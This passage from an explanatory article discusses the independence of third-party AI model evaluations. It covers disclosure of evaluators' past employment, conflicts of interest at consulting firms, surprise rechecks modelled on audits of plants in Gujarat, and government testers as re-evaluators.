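According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to testing models. Their objection is reasonable, because a rule that barred anyone who had recently worked for an AI company would remove some of the people best able to notice a misleading test. A disclosure rule like the one at PNAS would exclude no one, so it seems an easy first step, though readers would have to decide for themselves how much a past job matters.

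Larger firms could add staff. The defense contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. But its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A big consulting firm may also want to sell other services to the company it is evaluating.

Surprise rechecks would use scarce experts well, because a second evaluator would repeat only a sample of the first one's tests. They would work best if the second evaluator had nothing to gain from the developer or the first evaluator. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the rechecks came from colleges that never competed to audit the plants in the experiment, but Duflo and colleagues still worried that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. Government testers, such as the federal Center for AI Standards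 and Innovation, could recheck AI evaluations. They don't depend on developers for fees, though they currently get access to unreleased models only if developers agree to give it.
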